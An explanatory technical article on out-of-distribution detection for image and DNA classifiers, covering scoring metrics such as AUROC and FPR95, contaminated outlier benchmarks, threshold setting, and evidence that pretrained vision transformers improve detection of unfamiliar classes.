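# Out-of-distribution detection with large pretrained vision transformers, and whether they remove the need for outlier data

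## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside what a trained model can handle. In image classification, its most common setting, these are pictures of things that belong to none of the classifier's classes. For example, CIFAR-100 is a standard set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, including sunflowers, turtles and camels but not horses. A classifier trained on it has no output for "none of these". It computes one number per class and returns the class with the largest, so it labels a photograph of a horse as another class, such as camel or cattle, possibly with a confidence above 90%.

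An out-of-distribution detector works alongside the classifier and flags the horse, so that a person can look at the picture or the system can decline to answer. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the medical example of a model that tells certain kinds of skin lesion apart. Once in a clinic, the model may receive images of a different skin condition or of skin with no lesion. It will still return the name of a lesion.

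Since 2021, vision transformers pretrained on very large image collections have made out-of-distribution detectors much better, in some tests without any outliers in the training data. Builders may still need to collect outliers, depending on what they use them for.

### Outliers, near and far

In-distribution data are inputs from the same source and the same classes as the classifier's training data. An outlier, or out-of-distribution input, belongs to none of those classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work had not defined "out-of-distribution" mathematically and proposed a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that covers about 40 detection methods. They call a distribution of inputs and labels out-of-distribution, relative to a reference distribution, if for any share below 100% some region holds more than that share of its probability and almost none of the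 reference distribution's. In their example, a picture of a car with the label "car" has probability zero in a dataset of animals. The definition compares whole distributions, but a detector has to judge one image at a time, so in practice people use the list of classes to decide what counts as an outlier.

Some outliers are much harder to detect than others. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan illustrate this with a CIFAR-100 classifier in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Images from CIFAR-10, a sister dataset whose ten classes include horses, frogs and ships, are near outliers because they resemble the training classes. Digits from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, are far outliers. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, several methods of the time scored about 99% on SVHN, while the best published score on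 CIFAR-10 was about 85%.

Benchmarks distinguish near outliers from far ones in more than one way. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near outliers differ from the training images only in their class, while far outliers also look obviously different. That works for the two CIFAR sets, which come from the same parent collection of tiny images. It works less well for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the outlier sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so a "near" outlier may simply be one that has so far been hard to detect.

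An input can differ from the training data in its class or only in its appearance. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a Google study of reliability in large models, illustrates the difference with a dog classifier. A photograph of a coyote shows a new class. A drawing of a dog is a covariate shift, meaning that the input's appearance has changed but its correct label has not. A good system flags the coyote and still labels the drawing a dog, but many detectors flag the drawing too.

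The vocabulary has changed, so it is easy to misread older papers alongside newer ones. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term "out-of-distribution detection" to a 2016 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. Tran and colleagues observe that recent work applies "out-of-distribution" to test data with any kind of shift, such as drawings of dogs, and they call the detection of new classes "open set recognition". Here, "outlier" means an input from a new class unless the text names another kind of shift.

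### From an image to class probabilities

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer, the standard network design for language, directly to pieces of an image. The network cuts the image into square patches; an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a code for the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers built around self-attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted sum of all the patches' vectors. The network computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so it can combine information about an ear in one corner with information about a muzzle in another. At the end of the stack, a single vector represents the whole image, and its entries are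 the features. The last layer multiplies the features by another learned matrix to give one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into class probabilities that add up to 100%.

This design builds in few assumptions about images. A convolutional network, the older standard, slides small filters across the picture and so treats a shape the same way wherever it appears, while a transformer has to learn that from data. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size. Vision transformers pretrained on much larger collections matched or beat the best results on several benchmarks.

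That first stage, training on a large general dataset, is pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on the task's own data, for example the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, normally with a new last layer that has the right number of classes. A large model that people pretrain once and then adapt to many tasks is a foundation model, a term that Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, reserve for networks pretrained on massive and diverse data. Work on outlier detection returns constantly to three image collections and two models:

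- ImageNet-1k has about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and serves both for pretraining and as the in-distribution set in many tests.
- ImageNet-21k is the larger collection behind it, with roughly 21,000 classes.
- JFT is Google's in-house collection of labelled images, bigger again and not public.
- CLIP, from OpenAI, pairs an image network with a text network, pretrained on 400 million images with their captions so that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors.
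- DINOv2, from Meta, is a vision transformer pretrained on images without any labels.

### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a score function S(x), which assigns higher numbers to inputs that look more in-distribution, and a threshold λ. It accepts an input x if S(x) is at least λ and flags it as an outlier otherwise. Some papers use the opposite sign, so that higher scores indicate outliers, but the method is otherwise the same.

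The simplest score comes free with the classifier. It is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, the probability of whichever class came out on top. With z_c(x) for the logit of class c and K for the number of classes, and following the way *Igeood* (2022) writes it out,

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_{c}\;\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k(x)}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes. An image with logits 4, 1 and 0 gets an MSP of 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 94%. An image with logits 1.5, 1 and 0.5 gets 51%. A threshold of 70% accepts the first image and flags the second. This is the desired result if outliers tend to produce logits that are close together, as in the second image.

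Classifiers often assign high softmax confidence to unfamiliar images. Softmax divides 100% of the probability among the known classes, whatever the image. It also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10, 7 and 6 give the same top probability, 94%, as logits of 4, 1 and 0, and any information in their overall size is lost. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

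MSP can still be a usable way to sort inputs, even though it is a poor estimate of the chance of being right (a failure of calibration). In the same experiment, real digits scored even higher than noise images, and MSP ranked a digit above a noise image about 90% of the time. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, MSP ranked the in-distribution image above a photograph of an indoor or outdoor scene 95% of the time. Typeset letters were harder for the digit classifier to separate from digits. Its average confidence on them was 92%, and MSP ranked the digit higher 85% of the time. Other scores use the features, for instance by measuring how far an image lies from each training class, but most papers still report MSP alongside their own method.

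### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

The "percentage of the time" in those results is the AUROC, the most common measure in this literature. It is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outlier. The other relevant measure is FPR95, the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Better detectors have a higher AUROC and a lower FPR95.

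Both are easy to work out on a small example in which two invented detectors, A and B, score the same ten images, five in-distribution and five outliers.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution scores | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.10 |
| Outlier scores | 0.95, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Pairs in the right order | 20 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
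| AUROC | 80% | 80% |
| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Outliers accepted | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| FPR95 | 20% | 100% |

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one in-distribution image and one outlier, in which the in-distribution image scores higher. Five images of each type make 25 pairs. Detector A gives its highest score, 0.95, to an outlier, so the five pairs that include that outlier are in the wrong order and the other 20 are right. Detector B also gets 20 pairs right. Its five errors all involve the same in-distribution image, which has the lowest score of all, 0.10. Both detectors therefore have an AUROC of 20/25, or 80%.

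FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts at least 95% of in-distribution images. With only five such images, the detector must accept all five. Detector A does this with a threshold of 0.70 and also accepts one outlier. Detector B has to lower its threshold to 0.10 to accept its one badly scored image, so it accepts every outlier too. In a real test with thousands of images, a detector can reject the lowest-scoring 5% of in-distribution inputs, so a single badly scored image would do no harm. Detector B's problem would matter if more than 5% of in-distribution inputs got low scores.

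AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold is lowered. Detectors A and B have curves of different shapes with the same area under them, and FPR95 depends on one point on each curve.

That one point doesn't fully describe the detectors either. If rejecting a fifth of the ordinary images is acceptable, detector B can run at a threshold of 0.65 and catch every outlier. Detector A can catch every outlier only by rejecting all ten images. Which detector is better depends on whether missed outliers or rejected ordinary images do more harm.

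The ranking of detectors by FPR95 can reverse depending on which class counts as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found two incompatible definitions in the literature, and some papers that used the measure without a stated definition. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) counts in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the FPR95 defined above. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive, so their version sets the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and reports the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as outliers. On the ten images in the table, their version gives detector A 100% and detector B 20%, the reverse of the result under the first definition. The AUROC stays the same under either convention because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

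Real detectors show the same gap between the two measures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. On outliers from a small version of ImageNet, its AUROC was 99.1% and it accepted 4.3% of the outliers at the 95% setting. On scene photographs, the AUROC was only slightly lower, at 97.9%, but the share of outliers accepted rose to 11.4%. On the SVHN house numbers, the AUROC was 89.9% and the share accepted was 50.9%. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates an AUROC of 80% to 90% as "good" and anything higher as "excellent". ODIN's AUROC on the house numbers is at the top of the "good" range, even though it accepted about half of them.

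Neither measure accounts for how rare outliers are in practice, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of outliers in the test data. The AUPR of a detector that guesses at random changes with that proportion, so AUPR figures from tests with different proportions aren't directly comparable.

### Three uses of outlier data

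Builders of detectors use outliers for three purposes, and claims that a method "needs no outliers" often concern only one of them.

One way outlier data can be used is in training. Outlier exposure adds examples of outliers to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those examples.

Outlier data also helps in choosing a model or a setting. Many scores have parameters to tune, and there are several pretrained models to choose from. The threshold can be set without outliers, because the 95% rule uses only in-distribution images. But choosing detector A over detector B required counting the outliers each accepted, because their in-distribution scores gave no basis for the choice and their AUROC was the same.

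The last use is testing, which estimates how the finished detector will treat new outliers. The estimate is reliable only if the test outliers are kept separate from those used for training and tuning. If the training and test outliers share classes, the detector has learned to recognise those classes, and the problem becomes ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues report that the first version of their benchmark had this overlap. They also list several earlier papers that tuned settings on the test outliers, which makes the results look better than they would be on unfamiliar data.

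Their revised CIFAR-10 benchmark keeps training, validation and test outliers separate. The training outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes, chosen to avoid every class in the test. The validation outliers, used for choosing settings, are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The near test outliers are CIFAR-100 and the remaining Tiny ImageNet images, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1k they supply validation and test outliers but no training outliers, because they found it hard to collect images whose classes didn't overlap with the test.

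Whether pretraining makes outlier data unnecessary needs a separate answer for each of these three uses, as the 2021 result that started much of this work shows. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, without any outliers, and raised the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from the previous best of about 85% to 96%. This is evidence about whether training needs outliers. However, the 96% comes from the better of two scores they tried, and they used CIFAR-10 images both to find out which score was better and to measure the result.

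Pretraining data can also include the categories used as outliers. SSB-hard, one of the near-outlier sets in the ImageNet-1k benchmark, consists of 980 categories taken from ImageNet-21k. A model pretrained with labels on all of ImageNet-21k has already been trained to recognize those categories.

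## Choosing test outliers and a rejection threshold

A test of an outlier detector needs in-distribution images, outliers and a threshold. In-distribution images are easy to find, because most labelled datasets include some that the classifier never trains on. Outliers are harder to find because, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?*, nobody can sample at random from everything a deployed model might receive. Whoever builds the test has to choose the outliers, and the result describes performance only on those.

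### Near outliers, far outliers and unit tests

For the skin-lesion classifier, near outliers would be photographs of other skin conditions, ideally from the same clinic and camera. Far outliers could be photographs of a form or the floor. Unit tests are simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject, such as a solid black image like the frame a camera sends when something covers the lens.

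Using the same camera for both groups matters because a detector can otherwise separate them by how the images look rather than by what they show. Some older papers used outlier sets of resized photographs with obvious resizing artefacts. Zhang and colleagues left two such sets out of OpenOOD because the artefacts made detection trivial.

Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 unit tests for ImageNet classifiers, each with 400 images that copy the sizes and file formats of ImageNet pictures. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the usual 95% threshold. They report the number of failed tests separately from the results on photographs. Tests that look redundant can still be informative, because some detectors reject most single-colour images but accept every black one. Many combinations of model and score fail at least one test, including some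 that do well on photographs.

### In-distribution images among the outliers

An outlier set is useful only if its images really are outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as an outlier for ImageNet-1k if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each of twelve commonly used sets against this definition, leaving out the unclear ones. In three of the sets, more than half the images were in-distribution.

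| Outlier set | Contents | In-distribution images | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of place | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| Species | living things, from the nature site iNaturalist | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21k classes distant from the 1,000 | 53.4% | 50.7% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21k classes close to the 1,000 | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| COOD | filtered ImageNet-21k classes | 38.2% | 36.3% |
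| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21k classes | 32.1% | 30.5% |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes from an earlier ImageNet contest | 26.9% | 25.6% |
| Textures | objects with one of 47 patterns | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k images that fooled one classifier | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| OpenImage-O | hand-picked photographs from Open Images | 4.9% | 4.7% |
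| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% | 2.4% |

The last column follows from the definition of FPR95. Suppose 20% of the "outliers" are really in-distribution, and a perfect detector rejects every true outlier. Its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, including 95% of the mislabelled ones, so its FPR95 is 0.95 × 20% = 19% even though it rejects every true outlier. Its AUROC also falls to 90%. It ranks all the true outliers correctly, which contributes 80%, but a mislabelled image outscores an ordinary in-distribution image half of the time, which adds only half of the remaining 20%.

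This calculation assumes that mislabelled images score like other in-distribution images. Some will score lower because the familiar object is small or partly hidden, so the real floor may be lower. The contamination rates are also estimates from 400 images, with a margin of error of up to about five percentage points.

Some of the errors come from overlapping class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1k. Others appear only in individual pictures, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures or a plate next to a table knife, so removing classes with overlapping names does not catch them.

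Contamination can also make a better detector look worse. In one photograph, a flying fox hangs near some oranges. Orange is an ImageNet-1k class, but flying fox is not. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the test counted an error. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted a correct rejection. The strict definition is debatable here, since a user looking for unfamiliar animals would want the flying fox flagged, but ResNet-50 was counted as correct because it failed to recognise anything in the picture.

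When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the in-distribution images from their sample of Species, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each training class. The contaminated sample had therefore understated the difference between the two scores.

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace these sets. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, of which 35 come from Species, 7 from a collection of food photographs, and the rest from other datasets and websites.

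They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and excluded anything that could fall under any keyword of an ImageNet-1k class. They excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though the class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals remained eligible because they do not belong to ImageNet's "sea lion" class.

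They then looked at every image themselves. The screen showed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image to remind them of relevant classes among the 1,000. They removed any image with a visible ImageNet-1k object, any doubtful image, and any image in which the outlier itself wasn't visible, such as a photograph of animal tracks.

NINCO is a small set of deliberately difficult cases. With about 92 images per class, the measured error rate for a single class can be off by ten percentage points by chance. More than half of the classes are species, so the average mostly reflects how a detector handles unfamiliar organisms.

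### OpenOOD and ImageNet-OOD

OpenOOD combines several outlier sets in one suite. As of mid-2026, its project description still centred on version 1.5 and its four main benchmarks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k. For ImageNet-1k, the near outliers are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far outliers are iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. The test uses 45,000 in-distribution images, and another 5,000 are for choosing settings, along with 1,763 outliers from OpenImage-O.

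The suite also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds covariate-shifted images to the in-distribution set. These include blurred and noisy photographs, drawings and sculptures of ImageNet objects, and newly collected ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that most methods lost more than ten points of AUROC on near outliers in this test. With a ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%.

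OpenOOD has no unit tests, and two of its five ImageNet outlier sets, SSB-hard and Textures, are heavily contaminated according to Bitterwolf and colleagues' count. Its main score for near outliers is the average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO. Under the assumption used in the table above, a perfect detector would score about 79% on SSB-hard and 100% on NINCO, for an average of about 90%. The best result in Zhang and colleagues' paper was 82.2%, about 8 points below that maximum.

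Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) argue in *ImageNet-OOD* that sets like NINCO and OpenImage-O may differ from ImageNet in hidden ways because their images come from other sources, and that a detector can detect those differences instead of the new class. Their own set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21k, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1k.

Yang and colleagues removed every class that contains, or is contained in, an ImageNet-1k class. They also removed all living things, because the class hierarchy is unreliable for them. For example, "herbivore" includes pictures of cattle but has no link to the cattle class. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the ImageNet-1k ones, which ruled out the viola because it looks like a violin.

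Most of the progress over MSP disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, three newer scores beat MSP's AUROC by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but differed from it by +0.7, 0 and −0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD. The best of the eight alternatives to MSP gained 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD. This is good evidence that the choice of outliers can create an apparent improvement, although the experiment included no vision transformers.

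ImageNet-OOD has no far outliers or unit tests, and it leaves out unfamiliar animals and plants, which are among the hardest cases in NINCO. Its images were also checked more quickly. The final review for mislabelled images took six hours, or about 1.5 images per second if one person did it, which is too fast to search each background for 1,000 kinds of object. All of ImageNet-OOD's classes also appear in ImageNet-21k, a common pretraining dataset. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD have largely opposite weaknesses, so a result is more convincing if it holds on both.

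### Setting the threshold

Setting the threshold takes only in-distribution images, but they must be images that the classifier did not train on. A network tends to be more confident on its training images, so a threshold based on those would reject too many new ones. With 5,000 held-out images, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score S(x) of each image.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
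3. Set λ to the 251st score, so that the 250 images below it, or 5%, are rejections.

The true acceptance rate on new images will then be within about 0.6 percentage points of 95%, nineteen times out of twenty. With only 100 held-out images, the margin is more than four points.

This fixes the rate of false alarms as long as new images resemble the held-out ones. A new camera or a foggy lens can change that rate. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with thresholds that rejected 75% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. With MSP, the detector also rejected 18% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 41.9% of correctly labelled drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and 53.6% of correctly labelled images with blur, noise and similar damage. ViM, a newer score that combines features and logits, did worse, rejecting 22.2%, 68.8% and 85.3% of the same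 three groups. If the inputs are likely to vary in appearance, the held-out images should vary in the same way.

The procedure uses no outliers, so it cannot show how many the detector misses. Counting missed outliers requires a test with outliers, as the earlier comparison of detectors A and B showed.

### How many rejected images are outliers

FPR95 is a share of the outliers, so predicting what an operator will see also requires the number of outliers. Suppose 100,000 images arrive and 1% of them are outliers. The threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and the detector has an FPR95 of 18.4%, as does one of the scores described later.

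The detector rejects 816 of the 1,000 outliers and accepts the other 184. It also rejects 4,950 (5%) of the 99,000 in-distribution images. Someone who reviews all 5,766 rejected images will find that about 14% are outliers.

With π for the share of outliers among incoming images and F for the FPR95, the share of rejections that are outliers is

$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F)+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

The result depends heavily on π:

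| Outliers among 100,000 images | Outliers rejected | Outliers missed | Good images rejected | Outliers among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82 | 18 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 816 | 184 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 10% | 8,160 | 1,840 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 50% | 40,800 | 9,200 | 2,500 | 94% |

Benchmarks can be close to the bottom row. OpenOOD's ImageNet test has 45,000 in-distribution images, and SSB-hard alone adds 49,000 outliers. Many deployed systems will be closer to the top, where most of the same detector's alarms are false.

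A better detector doesn't help much at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. If 1,000 of 100,000 images are outliers, a detector that catches all of them still rejects 4,950 good images, so only 17% of its rejections are outliers. The operator has to accept more in-distribution images to reduce the false alarms. Accepting 99% cuts them to 990, and if the detector still caught half of the outliers, about a third of its rejections would be outliers. Only a test with outliers can show whether it would catch half. The right threshold also depends on how the harm of a missed outlier compares with the work of reviewing false alarms. Hundreds of unnecessary reviews may be justified to avoid missing a skin cancer, but not to avoid mislabelling a holiday photograph.

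### Common mistakes in published tests

The first thing to check in a published result is how the researchers chose their settings. If they tried twenty settings on the test outliers and reported the best, part of the improvement is luck and part is a fit to those outliers. OpenOOD prevents this by providing separate validation outliers. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose their setting without real outliers. Their score compares the largest logit with the next largest ones, and they choose how many to include using at most 100 in-distribution images, plus artificial outliers made by blending those images' features and adding noise.

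The choice of test outliers can also favour some detectors. ImageNet-O contains only images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident, which puts MSP with a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage against any other combination of detector and model. Liang and colleagues still use ImageNet-O, but alongside NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

An average over outlier classes can hide classes that a detector rarely rejects. The best detector in Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, a pretrained vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the NINCO classes. Yet it accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. For a wildlife survey in the Galápagos, the fur seal result matters far more than the average. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class, so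 that readers can look up the outliers they expect to encounter.

A test with only far outliers can rank two scores in the opposite order from a test with near outliers. On Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1k benchmark with a ResNet-50, ViM had a higher AUROC than MSP on far outliers (92.7% against 85.2%) but a lower one on near outliers (72.1% against 76.0%). Contamination in SSB-hard could explain part of that reversal, but ViM also did worse with a ResNet-50 on NINCO, where it accepted 78.6% of the outliers and MSP accepted 72.4%.

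## Evidence from images, genomes and text that pretraining helps

A classifier trained only on CIFAR-100 needs to learn just enough to tell its 100 classes apart. These include camels but not horses, so training doesn't reward features that distinguish the two. A network pretrained on the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k must learn many more distinctions, and a detector can use those that remain after fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that pretraining makes a classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts, meaning superficial cues that happen to separate the training classes. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it directly, but they do measure how much pretraining improves detection on photographs and bacterial DNA.

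### Images: CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

Fort and colleagues took public networks pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned every layer on the CIFAR-100 training images, without outliers. They then scored test images from CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 with MSP and with Mahalanobis distance. The last two rows of the table come from the final version of their paper.

| Network | Design | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
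|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | convolutional | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT R101x3 | convolutional, larger | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | image patches, no attention | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| R50+ViT-B/16 | convolutional layers, then a transformer | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | larger vision transformer | 94.7% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
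| Ensemble | several vision transformers | not given | 98.1% | 95.2% |

The best earlier result was about 85%, so the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 15% to 4%. MSP alone reached 92%, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking the better of the two scores. The well-known 96% figure comes from R50+ViT-B/16, a hybrid network that is partly convolutional.

An AUROC of 96% still allows many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers, Mahalanobis distance on the hybrid network wrongly flagged 18.7% of the ordinary images, and MSP wrongly flagged 37.7%.

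Pretraining helped much less with far outliers. The same network reached an AUROC of 97.8% on the SVHN house numbers, slightly below the roughly 99% that several earlier methods had achieved, and 99.0% on textures. On photographs of scenes, which are harder to separate from CIFAR-100 than digits are, it reached 94.0%, against 82% in an earlier study. When the researchers swapped the two datasets, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and using CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the hybrid network reached 98.5%.

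Some of the remaining errors come from the test images. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector scored as most similar to CIFAR-100 included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer, and both animals are CIFAR-100 classes. CIFAR-10's automobile class also includes vans, which appear in CIFAR-100's bus class. The house numbers that the detector misclassified included wavy digits that look like worms, another CIFAR-100 class.

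Fort and colleagues estimated human performance by doing a version of the task themselves. The screen showed 20 images at a time, drawn at random from the two datasets, and the person clicked those that belonged to any CIFAR-10 class. Over three sessions and 3,780 images, the average AUROC was 95.9%. This version was easier than the detector's main task because the person had to remember only ten classes instead of 100. They don't claim that this score is the best a human could do.

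The human and detector AUROCs of 96% are not directly comparable. A click is a yes-or-no answer, so the human AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 images left alone. A detector's AUROC measures its whole ranking of the images and is usually higher than the same average at any one threshold. The hybrid network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 is the closest match to the human task. At the threshold that catches 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, it wrongly flags 6.9% of the CIFAR-10 images, so its average is about 94%, slightly below the person's 96%.

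### Whether the transformer explains the gain

Accuracy on the known classes doesn't explain why the vision transformers did better than the convolutional networks. BiT R101x3 classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than ViT-B/16 (91.6% against 91.0%), yet its AUROC was five points lower with Mahalanobis distance and eight points lower with MSP. Among vision transformers, however, Fort and colleagues found that those with lower accuracy after fine-tuning also had lower AUROCs.

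Self-attention doesn't explain the difference either. MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches like a vision transformer, but instead of self-attention it combines them with layers whose weights are the same for every image. It reached 95.3%, almost the same as ViT-B/16. Convolutions didn't seem to hurt, since the hybrid network scored slightly higher than the pure transformer of the same size. The advantage may come from something else that ViT and MLP-Mixer share, such as their pretraining.

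Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps designs such as ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. The table can't establish this, because it has no versions of these networks trained on CIFAR-100 alone. It does show that pretraining on ImageNet-21k is not enough by itself to beat the previous best, since the smaller BiT network had that pretraining and still scored lower, at 82%.

The labels used in pretraining seem to matter too. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They describe its pretraining as using ImageNet-21k without labels. The model reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so for a fair comparison they stopped fine-tuning a label-pretrained ViT-B/16 early, at about the same accuracy. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 88.8% for the DINO model and 93.1% for the label-pretrained model, which rose to 95.5%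 with full fine-tuning. The 4.3-point gap at similar accuracy could come from the labels or from some other difference between the two pretrained models. The DINO model still beat the earlier record of 85% with Mahalanobis distance, but not with MSP, which gave 81.3%.

*Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection* (Jouet, Duhart and colleagues, 2023) also reports that pretrained vision transformers detect outliers better than pretrained convolutional networks, this time with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The result adds little to the case for transformers because model size alone could explain it. The vision transformer has 87 million parameters, while the convolutional network, ResNet-18, has 11 million. The outliers also include resized photographs, which may contain the telltale artefacts mentioned earlier.

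### Genomes: bacteria discovered later

Laboratories identify bacteria in a sample by sequencing DNA fragments and matching them to known groups. Fort and colleagues note that 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from bacteria that nobody has yet studied.

They used a benchmark that Jie Ren and colleagues built in 2019, which separates the classes by date of discovery:

- The ten in-distribution classes are bacteria discovered before 2011.
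- The validation outliers are 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016.
- The test outliers are another 60 classes discovered after 2016.

Each input is a sequence of 250 letters, each standing for one of the four DNA bases. Splitting by date reproduces the real problem, because a classifier built today will be used on bacteria discovered later. The outliers are also near the training data, since every input is bacterial DNA in the same format.

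Fort and colleagues replaced the earlier detector's convolutional network with a small transformer trained like BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in hidden words. They hid 15% of the DNA letters and trained the transformer to predict them. It got 48% right, against 25% for guessing at random among the four letters. They then added a last layer for the ten known classes and fine-tuned the whole network with labels.

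| Network | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 85.9% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| Pretrained transformer | 89.8% | 77.5% | 73.5% |

The improvement is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was below one percentage point. The detector's mistakes also became easier to understand. With the pretrained transformer, Fort and colleagues found a clearer relationship between AUROC and genetic distance from the ten known classes, as one would expect if more distant bacteria are easier to flag. With the convolutional network and Mahalanobis distance, genetic distance explained none of the variation in AUROC between the 60 outlier classes.

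The new detector is still far from usable. To catch 95% of the sequences from unknown bacteria, it would also flag 68% of the sequences from known ones, compared with 78% for the old detector.

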